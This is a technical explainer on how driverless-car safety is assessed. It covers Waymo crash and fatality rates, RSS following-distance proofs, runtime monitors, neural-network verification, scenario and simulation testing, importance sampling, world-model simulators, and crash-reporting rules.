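Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). This is almost exactly the RAND figure, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and at least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars.

On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco, with another car behind it, when a human-driven SUV hit the line of cars at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Shaban, an NBC Bay Area reporter, identified it from federal records as the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

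The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. An empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car struck the fallen rider and drove off, according to a Waymo statement that Boing Boing (2025) quotes from local news.

On 7 August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who was crossing the street outside a crosswalk. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the impact threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour. He struck the left rear side of the car and later died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

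The count may rise. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* reports that a car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, apparently at speed, and that the car's driver was taken to hospital in critical condition.

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash does not, because it happened after June and in a city that the total excludes. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the national rate of 1.09, but two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% upper bound is about 6.3 divided by the mileage, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. It is therefore unlikely that deaths occur in crashes with Waymo cars at much more than twice the national rate. The true rate could be far below the human one or somewhat above it.

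That count is biased against Waymo because the national figure includes each death only once, however many vehicles were involved. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* instead divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. It calls the resulting 3.2-fold difference "almost meaningless" because there is too little data.

An analyst could also count only the deaths that a Waymo caused. Published accounts report no such deaths, which gives an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles, equal to the national rate. But the national rate includes some deaths that no driver caused, such as when a pedestrian steps out too late for anyone to stop. Removing these would lower the benchmark and raise the number of miles Waymo needs to meet it.

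The national rate is a poor match in other ways. It covers rural highways and freeways, whereas Waymo drives mostly on city streets. It also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Waymo's cars drive many of their miles empty, when a crash cannot kill an occupant. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and reports them only within a wider category of serious injury or worse. Its much lower injury rate makes a lower death rate plausible but does not prove it, because a rare fault at high speed might kill people while hardly affecting the number of injuries.

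### Why old miles count for less in new cities

Waymo's total mileage is also spread unevenly across cities. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of the miles, while Atlanta has 8.6 million. Even with no deaths in Atlanta, the upper bound on the death rate from that city's miles alone would be about 35 per 100 million miles, or 32 times the national rate. Any useful claim about deaths in Atlanta therefore has to use evidence from other cities.

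Insurers have a standard way to decide how much to borrow. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts it to driverless cars. In its classical form, the estimate for a city is

Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate across cities)

where Z, the credibility weight, lies between 0 and 1. It rises as the city accumulates experience, and it is also higher when cities differ a lot, because the average is then a worse guide. If a city's own rate is 2 crashes per million miles, the average is 4 and Z is 0.3, the estimate is 3.4.

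Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes of all kinds over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weights on each city's own record were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even in cities where Waymo had driven for years, more than half of each estimate came from the pooled average. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so a city's own record would get almost no weight in an estimate of its death rate.

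A city that Waymo has just entered has a weight of zero. More driving in Phoenix makes the Phoenix estimate more precise, but much of the uncertainty about Miami remains no matter how many miles Waymo drives in Phoenix, because those miles reveal little about how much cities differ. To reduce that uncertainty, Waymo needs experience in more cities, or a good reason to think that Miami resembles a city where it already drives. Jang trained a model to measure such resemblance from road layouts, population and past crashes. It doesn't rely on distance, which is a bad guide because central Phoenix may have more in common with central Austin than with its own suburbs. Jang calculates that an analyst would need about twelve cities to detect whether this model improves the estimates.

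Software complicates the transfer further, because a release that does well on the wide streets of Phoenix may do worse in San Francisco. A new type of road can cause the same problem within one city. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles on city streets provided little evidence of how its cars would handle construction zones on freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department ordered the company off the state's freeways in November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard", after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

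### Proving a safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, estimates that demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that a developer would have to start again after each software change. The paper therefore proposes an approach based on proof, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the duty to drive carefully into mathematical rules. A car that obeys these rules should never cause a crash, provided that the assumptions hold.

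The simplest rule sets a safe distance behind another car. It starts from the worst case the authors consider reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and during that time it is still accelerating. It then brakes, but only at a rate it can always achieve. The safe distance is the stopping distance of the rear car minus that of the front car:

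d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the rear car's guaranteed braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the rule requires no gap.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is moving at 21 metres per second. It needs another 21² ÷ 8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore

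10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

or about two seconds of driving, close to what driving instructors recommend.

The proof shows that if the rear car keeps at least this distance, and brakes as the rule requires once the gap becomes too small, it will not hit the car in front. RSS has similar rules for cars side by side, for right of way and for places where something blocks the view. If every road user obeyed all the rules, and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. If only one car obeys them, it will not cause a crash, but others can still hit it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

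The physical assumptions can fail. If the road is slippery and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², a 40-metre gap is too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the stopped front car at about 10.5 metres per second (23 miles per hour). The front car may also stop faster than any brakes allow, for example by hitting a truck. If it stopped instantly, the safe distance would be 65 metres.

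Someone also has to choose the values used in the formula. If the developer assumed its own car could always brake at 8 m/s², the formula would require a gap of only 13 metres. The proof would still be valid, but the car would be much less safe on a wet road. Larger safety margins also cause problems, because other drivers will keep moving into a long gap and forcing the car to drop back.

The most important assumption is that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. The formula takes the distance and speed of the car in front as given, but a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar and lidar. If the software places the front car 4 metres too far away, the rear car can follow the rule exactly and still hit it at 13 miles per hour. If the software doesn't detect the front car at all, it can't apply the formula.

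Mobileye proposes using redundant sensing systems to reduce the driving needed to test perception. Suppose cameras alone miss something dangerous in one hour out of 100,000, and radar and lidar together do the same. If their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. By the zero-event rule, a developer could check each system's rate with about 300,000 hours of driving without a miss, which is feasible. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because spray can blind several sensors at once and software trained on similar examples may make the same mistakes. Developers therefore still need statistical evidence about perception, even though RSS removes much of the need for it in driving decisions.

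### Monitors that overrule the planner

A rule like this is also useful inside the car. Learned planners, the networks that choose a path, are too complicated to verify in full, but a simple program can check each path before the car follows it. Lui Sha described the general design, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to keep the system safe.

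Suppose the learned planner proposes staying at 20 metres per second, 38 metres behind another car. The monitor calculates that the safe distance is 40 metres, rejects the proposal and triggers the backup, which brakes at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is long enough. Engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the backup work. The planner can change with every software release without affecting that proof, which avoids part of the problem with relying on miles driven on older software. Waymo's separate onboard check of each planned path has a similar purpose, although the company has not published a proof for it.

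The monitor still needs to detect what is around the car. If it uses the same list of objects as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the list omits. It may be safer to have the monitor make a simpler check that depends less on learned software, such as whether anything solid is in the path. Such a monitor might have braked in time in the 2018 Uber crash, because it would have ignored the software's changing classifications. The drawback is false alarms. A plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust can look solid, and a car that brakes hard for either may cause a crash behind it.

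A proof that a car will always manage to stop does not show that the car is safe, because stopping can be dangerous. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI.

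### Verifying neural networks

Engineers would rather verify the learned software itself, and they can do this for small networks. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a required property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, whereas testing can only check a sample of them. For example, the set might contain every version of a photograph of a stop sign in which no pixel changes by more than 1 part in 255, and the property might be that the network still outputs "stop sign".

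Most verifiers work with ranges. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a second lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a neuron outputs twice the first minus the second. The output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for each layer, up to the final output. The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If a later neuron subtracts that output from itself, the result is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. Better verifiers track some of these dependencies and split the remaining problem into cases, though the number of cases can double with each neuron they split.

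Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every network. They still verified properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, made up of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. One property was that the system would not report the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

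Verifiers have since become much faster. The tool α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2025, partly by running the range calculations on graphics processors. The competition's test problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the properties checked for large networks are narrow, usually that very small changes to one picture do not change the network's answer. A proof of this kind for a thousand photographs of pedestrians covers only those photographs and near copies of them, not other pedestrians the car meets.

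Faster verifiers alone would not close this gap, because a proof needs a precise statement of what the network should do. Engineers could write that statement for the drone system in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a formula for the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian. One workaround is to have a second network define the images. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a network to produce runway pictures for any position of a taxiing aircraft, then analysed it together with the steering network. The resulting guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it may not cover an unusual shadow or a patch of snow.

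Some predictive systems are easier to verify than a car's perception because their inputs are numbers with a clear meaning. A bank can state exactly that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, must never lower an applicant's credit score. If the model is small enough, a verifier can check this for every possible applicant. The bank would still need repayment records to find out whether the scores are accurate.

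## Testing driving systems in simulation and on test tracks

Formal proofs cover only what engineers can state exactly, and a fleet takes years to drive enough miles to measure rare crashes. Developers therefore also test their cars in dangerous situations, sometimes on closed tracks but far more often in simulation. They call each situation a scenario, which is a short sequence of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

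### From a crash record to a test

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo builds its collision avoidance tests. Its engineers start with a structured list of the road users who could be involved in a conflict, where each one starts and ends, what manoeuvre each one makes and which signs or signals apply. They remove combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or fall outside the operational design domain. They then compare the list with national crash databases to check that it includes every known type of crash. Police reports seldom show what happened in the last seconds before impact, so the engineers also use dashcam footage, the SHRP2 driving study and recordings from Waymo's own cars.

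To simulate a scenario such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, engineers give it parameters with ranges, for example a car speed of 20 to 30 miles per hour and a distance of 10 to 40 metres, and then choose exact values for each test. Ten car speeds, ten distances, ten walking speeds, five light levels and five kinds of parked vehicle make 25,000 versions of this one scenario. Waymo tests representative values instead of every combination, and ignores details that hardly matter. For instance, when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes little difference whether the road has three lanes or five.

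### What counts as a pass

Waymo compares its software with NIEON, its model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. The model responds faster when a danger becomes obvious quickly. According to *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), the model then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, which it reaches in about 0.3 seconds. Waymo simulates the model braking in a straight line, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three results. This makes the benchmark harder to beat, because a human driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how it will turn out.

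Suppose the model is driving at 30 miles per hour, takes 0.8 seconds to respond, and brakes without swerving. It needs about 23 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the model stops in time. At 20 metres it hits her at about 17 miles per hour, and at 10 metres it hits her before it has begun to brake. Tests at 50 or 10 metres would reveal little, because almost any driver would pass at 50 and fail at 10. Waymo looks for the range in between by changing the model's response time. If a slower model does no worse in a group of scenarios, the engineers add more scenarios to that group.

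Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict. In each group, its software must do at least as well as the model driver, both on collisions and on crashes likely to cause serious injury, so a single collision does not fail a release. The model driver reacts faster in tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter in those tests.

Before its driverless launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The software met the standard, but readers cannot tell by how much, because Kusano and colleagues don't report what share of collisions the software and the model each avoided.

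The comparison also ignores how the car reached the dangerous situation. The model takes over at the car's own speed and position, so a car that approaches the parked van too fast makes the test harder for the model too. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release braked early and hard where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions, but its results relative to the model hardly changed. Waymo made no further changes, because the release still met the standard and Waymo's engineers considered the new behaviour more cautious.

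A car could do well on collision-avoidance tests by braking at every hint of danger. The benchmark in *BADAS-3.0* (2026) guards against this with 356 pairs of simulated scenarios, adapted from a track-test protocol by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. A system passes a pair only if it avoids the collision and raises no false alarm.

Researchers have also proposed successors to the NIEON model driver, which requires analysts to mark by hand when a conflict begins and when it becomes obvious. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which Waymo employees co-wrote, aims to derive the timing and choice of manoeuvre from a single theory of how drivers handle uncertainty. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes learning a reference driver from large recordings of human driving to judge ride quality as well as safety. Such recordings include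 distracted drivers, so a model that simply imitated them would set a lower standard than NIEON.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, whose experts did not know who would use their work or why, reconstructed 91 of them from police records and other evidence. The researchers excluded crashes involving roads or vehicles that did not match Waymo's service, leaving 72. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

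| Driver replaced | Simulations | Avoided by ordinary careful driving | Avoided by hard braking or swerving | Less severe crash | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move began the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because software can avoid many of these crashes just by not speeding or running red lights as the human driver did. Old crashes between human drivers also cannot include the new kinds of crash that software might cause. In the three crashes that did not change, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

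The 2022 study tested NIEON in the 16 conflicts that required hard braking or swerving. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The two-crash difference could easily be luck. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because the software had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, mainly because it responded earlier.

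Both studies used only one reconstruction of each crash and left out most of the surrounding traffic. The simulated sensors performed at their typical level rather than their worst. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the software avoided some crashes so narrowly that a small change in speed or position might have caused a collision.

### How much of the domain the tests cover

Nobody can list every situation that might arise in a city, so test coverage cannot be expressed as a simple percentage. When Waymo expanded from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers measured eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and 17 times as many scooter and skateboard riders passing fast and close. They added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

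Kusano and colleagues then compared the scenario library with test drives. They reviewed 419 cases in which a human operator had taken control and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have been in a collision initiated by another road user. The library did not cover 106 of these cases (25%), 46 of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases.

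That 25%, the share of recent conflicts that were new, is a rough estimate of the chance that the next conflict will be new too. If the share stayed near 25% after the additions, the library would still be far from complete. Kusano and colleagues do not report a later figure.

Draft UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, recommends judging coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, as well as how these interact, because none of them is enough alone.

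### Searching for rare failures

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for failures that a fixed library of scenarios may lack. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as changes in a pedestrian's pace or errors in the sensor readings. It earns a reward if the car crashes and loses points for every unlikely disturbance. Over many runs, it learns the most likely ways to make the car crash. Engineers can then fix a crash caused by a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb before one that requires a sprinting pedestrian and two simultaneous sensor errors. The search doesn't show how often the car would crash on real roads.

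Kusano and colleagues chose not to use adaptive methods in Waymo's collision tests because these methods would give each release different scenarios, making releases hard to compare. Waymo relies on other simulations and on road tests to find unknown failures.

Importance sampling estimates a crash rate from tests that contain far more danger than real traffic does. The tester gives each crash a weight that corrects for the excess:

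estimated crash probability = (1 ÷ n) × Σ c(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, x stands for the conditions in one run, and c(x) is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not. The conditions x have probability p(x) on real roads and q(x) in the test.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 drivers who cut in front of the car does so dangerously close, and that the car crashes in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is then 2 in 100,000. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 cut-ins would probably not include a single dangerous one. If the tester makes half of them dangerous, about 100 will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

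100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002

or 2 in 100,000, which is correct. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

The method depends on knowing how common the dangerous conditions are. If close cut-ins are twice as common as the tester believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The method also works badly when the car fails in conditions the tester considered safe. A single crash during an ordinary cut-in would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate about 100 times as high.

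Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied importance sampling to lane changes in 2016 and calculated that it made testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. Lane changes involve few variables, whereas a busy street has many road users whose actions can change every second. Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move when it was most likely to matter. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and add almost nothing to training, so the researchers removed them from the training data. They then tested a real automated car in virtual traffic on highway and urban test tracks. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic, and the importance-sampling weights kept the estimated crash rate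 unbiased.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a test that outside assessors can run, which combines fixed scenarios with a crash rate measured in realistic simulated traffic. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed only 6 of the 14 scenarios and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as human drivers. The test can therefore expose a weak system, but trials on much better systems would be needed to show whether it can distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

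### Replayed and reactive traffic

Developers can also test new software on old recordings. Waymo does this on a large scale, because it can simulate far more miles than its cars could drive before each release. In a simple replay, every other road user repeats the recorded movements no matter what the car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software, the vehicle behind may hit the car, although a real driver would have slowed down. A replay can also hide danger. A cyclist who braked because the old software signalled a turn will brake again even if the new software gives no signal.

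In a reactive simulation, other road users respond to the car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes combining this method with the use of recorded paths. Waymo first simulates only its own car and checks whether the new path overlaps with anyone's recorded path. If it does, Waymo simulates how the other road user would have responded.

The result of a simulated test depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. If they are too alert, they will prevent crashes that real drivers would not, and if they are too aggressive, the car will fail in situations it would never face on the road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared generated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. Two earlier generators, LD-scene and STRIVE, mostly made the other vehicle speed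 up instead. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduced the braking.

### Simulators that learn from video

A world model is a neural network that has learned from video to predict how a scene will continue. Developers can use one as a simulator. They give it a starting scene and a path for the car, and it generates what the car's sensors would record. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's path, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would record.

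Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings fail when the car moves far from its original route, because the recordings do not show what is there. A world model fills in the missing parts, which makes it more flexible, but those parts may be wrong.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found a serious error of this kind in two other world models, Vista and GEM. The researchers gave them scenes from 100 real crashes, starting half a second before impact, along with the path the car had taken. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the rest, the car often left its given path, or the other vehicle moved away or vanished. Driving datasets contain almost no crashes, so the models had learned to generate safe outcomes for dangerous situations. A developer who tested a planner in such a simulator would see many of the planner's fatal mistakes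 end harmlessly.

The researchers trained a new model on both crash videos and ordinary driving, and it generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of harmless clips from the same collection as the crash videos, but in no more than 1% of clips from a standard driving dataset. Even a 1% error rate is too high for counting crashes. If one clip in 1,000 leads to a collision, a simulator with that error rate will generate about ten false crashes for every real one.

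Waymo's world model may avoid this bias because it is built on Genie 3, which was trained on a much wider range of video than driving datasets contain. But Waymo's announcement doesn't include measurements of how often the model reproduces real collisions or generates false ones.

### How a simulator earns trust

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenario with the same software in the simulator and on a track. Before each new driverless launch, Waymo does this with about 70 scenarios, using soft dummies that the car can hit safely. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. A car that is further ahead has had less time to stop, so Waymo regards such errors as conservative.

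This evidence is useful, but it covers about 0.5% of the 13,000 scenarios. It also excludes conflicts with other vehicles, which make up about half of the scenarios, because hitting real cars is too dangerous. Comparing total collisions can also hide errors, since a simulator that produced five collisions in the wrong scenarios would pass if the track tests produced four in different ones.

To make the sensor data realistic, Waymo took most of it from real recordings in 2022. Test drivers staged a safe version of a conflict on a track, and engineers then changed the speeds or positions of the other road users to make it dangerous. They used fully synthetic data for situations too fast to stage or involving something a track lacked, such as light rail. They also repeated all the tests with simulated light fog.

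A simulator that gives the software unlimited time to compute will make it look safer than it is, so Waymo gives each software module a delay that it exceeds on the road only 5% of the time. The company also ran the full evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a group rarely changed by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, which is necessary for comparing releases, but it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate.

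The UN rules of June 2026 require simulators to be credible. UN guidelines from 2022 set out what to assess: the simulator's capabilities, how closely it matches real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and domain under test. A simulator may therefore be credible for braking on dry roads but not for driving in fog. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance to the new rules would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests, including some outside the operational design domain. They could use simulation for these tests, but only within the simulator's capabilities.

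### Track tests, supervised driving and disengagements

Track tests use the real car, including its brakes, tyres and sensors, but they are slow and staff have to stay safe. Waymo's teams first rehearse with only one vehicle or person moving at a time. They also mark the last point at which the car can brake and a line that nobody else may cross. Even soft dummy vehicles can't move fast enough to reproduce some highway conflicts.

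Supervised road tests expose driving systems to unstaged traffic, with an operator behind the wheel who takes control if something looks dangerous. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, mostly with such operators. Scanlon and colleagues report 47 collisions and minor contacts from that year, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened.

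A disengagement is a change from automated to human control. California has required companies that test with operators to report disengagements every year, and journalists have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. This figure is a poor measure of safety. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its software is worse. Cautious operators intervene more often than relaxed ones, and many of their interventions don't prevent any harm. A company that wants a better figure can also tell its operators to wait longer before intervening, which makes the tests more dangerous.

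An operator who isn't paying attention also lowers the disengagement count. The operator of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had been looking at a phone. The measure can't be used once a car has no operator. Simulating what would have happened if the operator had not intervened is more informative, because it separates interventions that prevented a crash from those that did not. The results are only as reliable as the simulator.

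### Failures these tests miss

Waymo's collision tests leave out component faults, conflicts that the car itself starts, and crashes that follow when the car has stopped or swerved to avoid something. The last kind is hard to predict because it depends on how other drivers react, as in the crash on US 101 after a Waymo stopped in the right lane.

The main gap is scenarios that nobody thought of. Automated searches only partly fill it, because they can vary only what someone has built into the simulator. Adaptive stress testing can try thousands of pedestrian walking speeds, but it cannot find a problem with school buses in a simulator that has none. A world model can generate almost any scenario, but an engineer still has to specify it.

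Someone also has to define what counts as a failure. A test that counted only collisions would have recorded the illegal passes of school buses in Austin as successes.

Most scenario tests also examine one car at a time. After the San Francisco power failure, Waymo explained that its software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation. The outage caused so many requests at once that the answers came late. A simulation of one car at a dark junction, with a remote worker free to answer, would not have revealed the delay.

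## Crash rates of driverless cars on public roads

On public roads, driverless cars also meet situations that nobody thought to simulate. Once a fleet has driven enough miles, analysts can compare its crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet has driven enough for this to work for injury crashes, but not yet for deaths. The main studies all find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Estimates of how much less vary, mainly because the studies count different crashes and compare the cars with different groups of drivers.

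### Why the comparison is hard

Companies running driverless cars have had to report more minor crashes than human drivers do. A driver in California or Texas generally has to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than $1,000 of damage. Until mid-2025, a company running driverless cars had to tell the federal government about almost any contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

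Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that the police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes. To correct for this, an analyst divides the number of reported injury crashes by 0.68, so 100 reported crashes become 147. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities.

The right benchmark for a fleet's crash rate is crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because a fleet's record is a count of its own crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Compared with the 1.9 figure, a fleet that crashed at the average rate would appear to crash 78% more often than average.

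Some streets are more dangerous than others, even within one city. Suppose drivers have 8 crashes per million miles in a dense centre and 2 in the suburbs. If local people do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average across the city is 3.2. A taxi fleet that did 70% of its driving there would have a rate of 6.2, even if its drivers were no worse than local drivers.

Finally, driverless cars are often empty, which lowers a fleet's injury rate without making its driving any better.

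### What companies must report

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 to find defects, and researchers later used the crash reports filed under it to study crash rates. The order applies to crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car can count as "involved" without touching anything if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's crash.

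NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, sets the current crash-reporting thresholds. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to an ADS crash after which any vehicle needs a tow. The company must report other ADS crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is smaller, this duty applies only when the ADS car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Makers of Level 2 systems don't have to report these less serious crashes.

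According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a company no longer has to report, for example, a crash in which another driver bumps its driverless car, does less than $1,000 of damage and hurts nobody. The number of reports can therefore fall without any change in the driving, so raw counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable.

The amended order does not require companies to report every crash with an alleged injury, although Waymo says it does. For example, no clause covers a crash in which a car taps a stopped Waymo from behind, does $600 of damage, and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no need for a hospital. The gap probably has little effect on Waymo's results, because companies must still report every crash that sets off an airbag, and those crashes show the same percentage reduction as injury crashes.

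The amended form also omitted the crash's zip code, which NHTSA restored in September 2025. An NHTSA notice from May 2026 describes the same deadlines and the same kind of damage threshold. The order runs until April 2028.

### How IIHS counted Waymo's crashes

These reports need a lot of cleaning before they can be analyzed. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the analysis behind the IIHS comparison of July 2026, started with 1,692 reports from all ADS companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were updates, or second reports of the same crash by another company, and removing them left 977 incidents. The paper then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. It also excluded two whose narratives were too incomplete to use, which left 736.

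For each of these crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An airbag deployment always counted as a "yes", but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and combined the two groups, which make up 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

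Waymo was the only company that published usable mileage, so it is the only one with a crash rate. Its cars had driven 49.957 million driverless miles, and human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over about 222 billion miles. Both figures leave out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. The rates are

64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles for Waymo

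901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles for human drivers

and 1.28 is 68% lower than 4.06.

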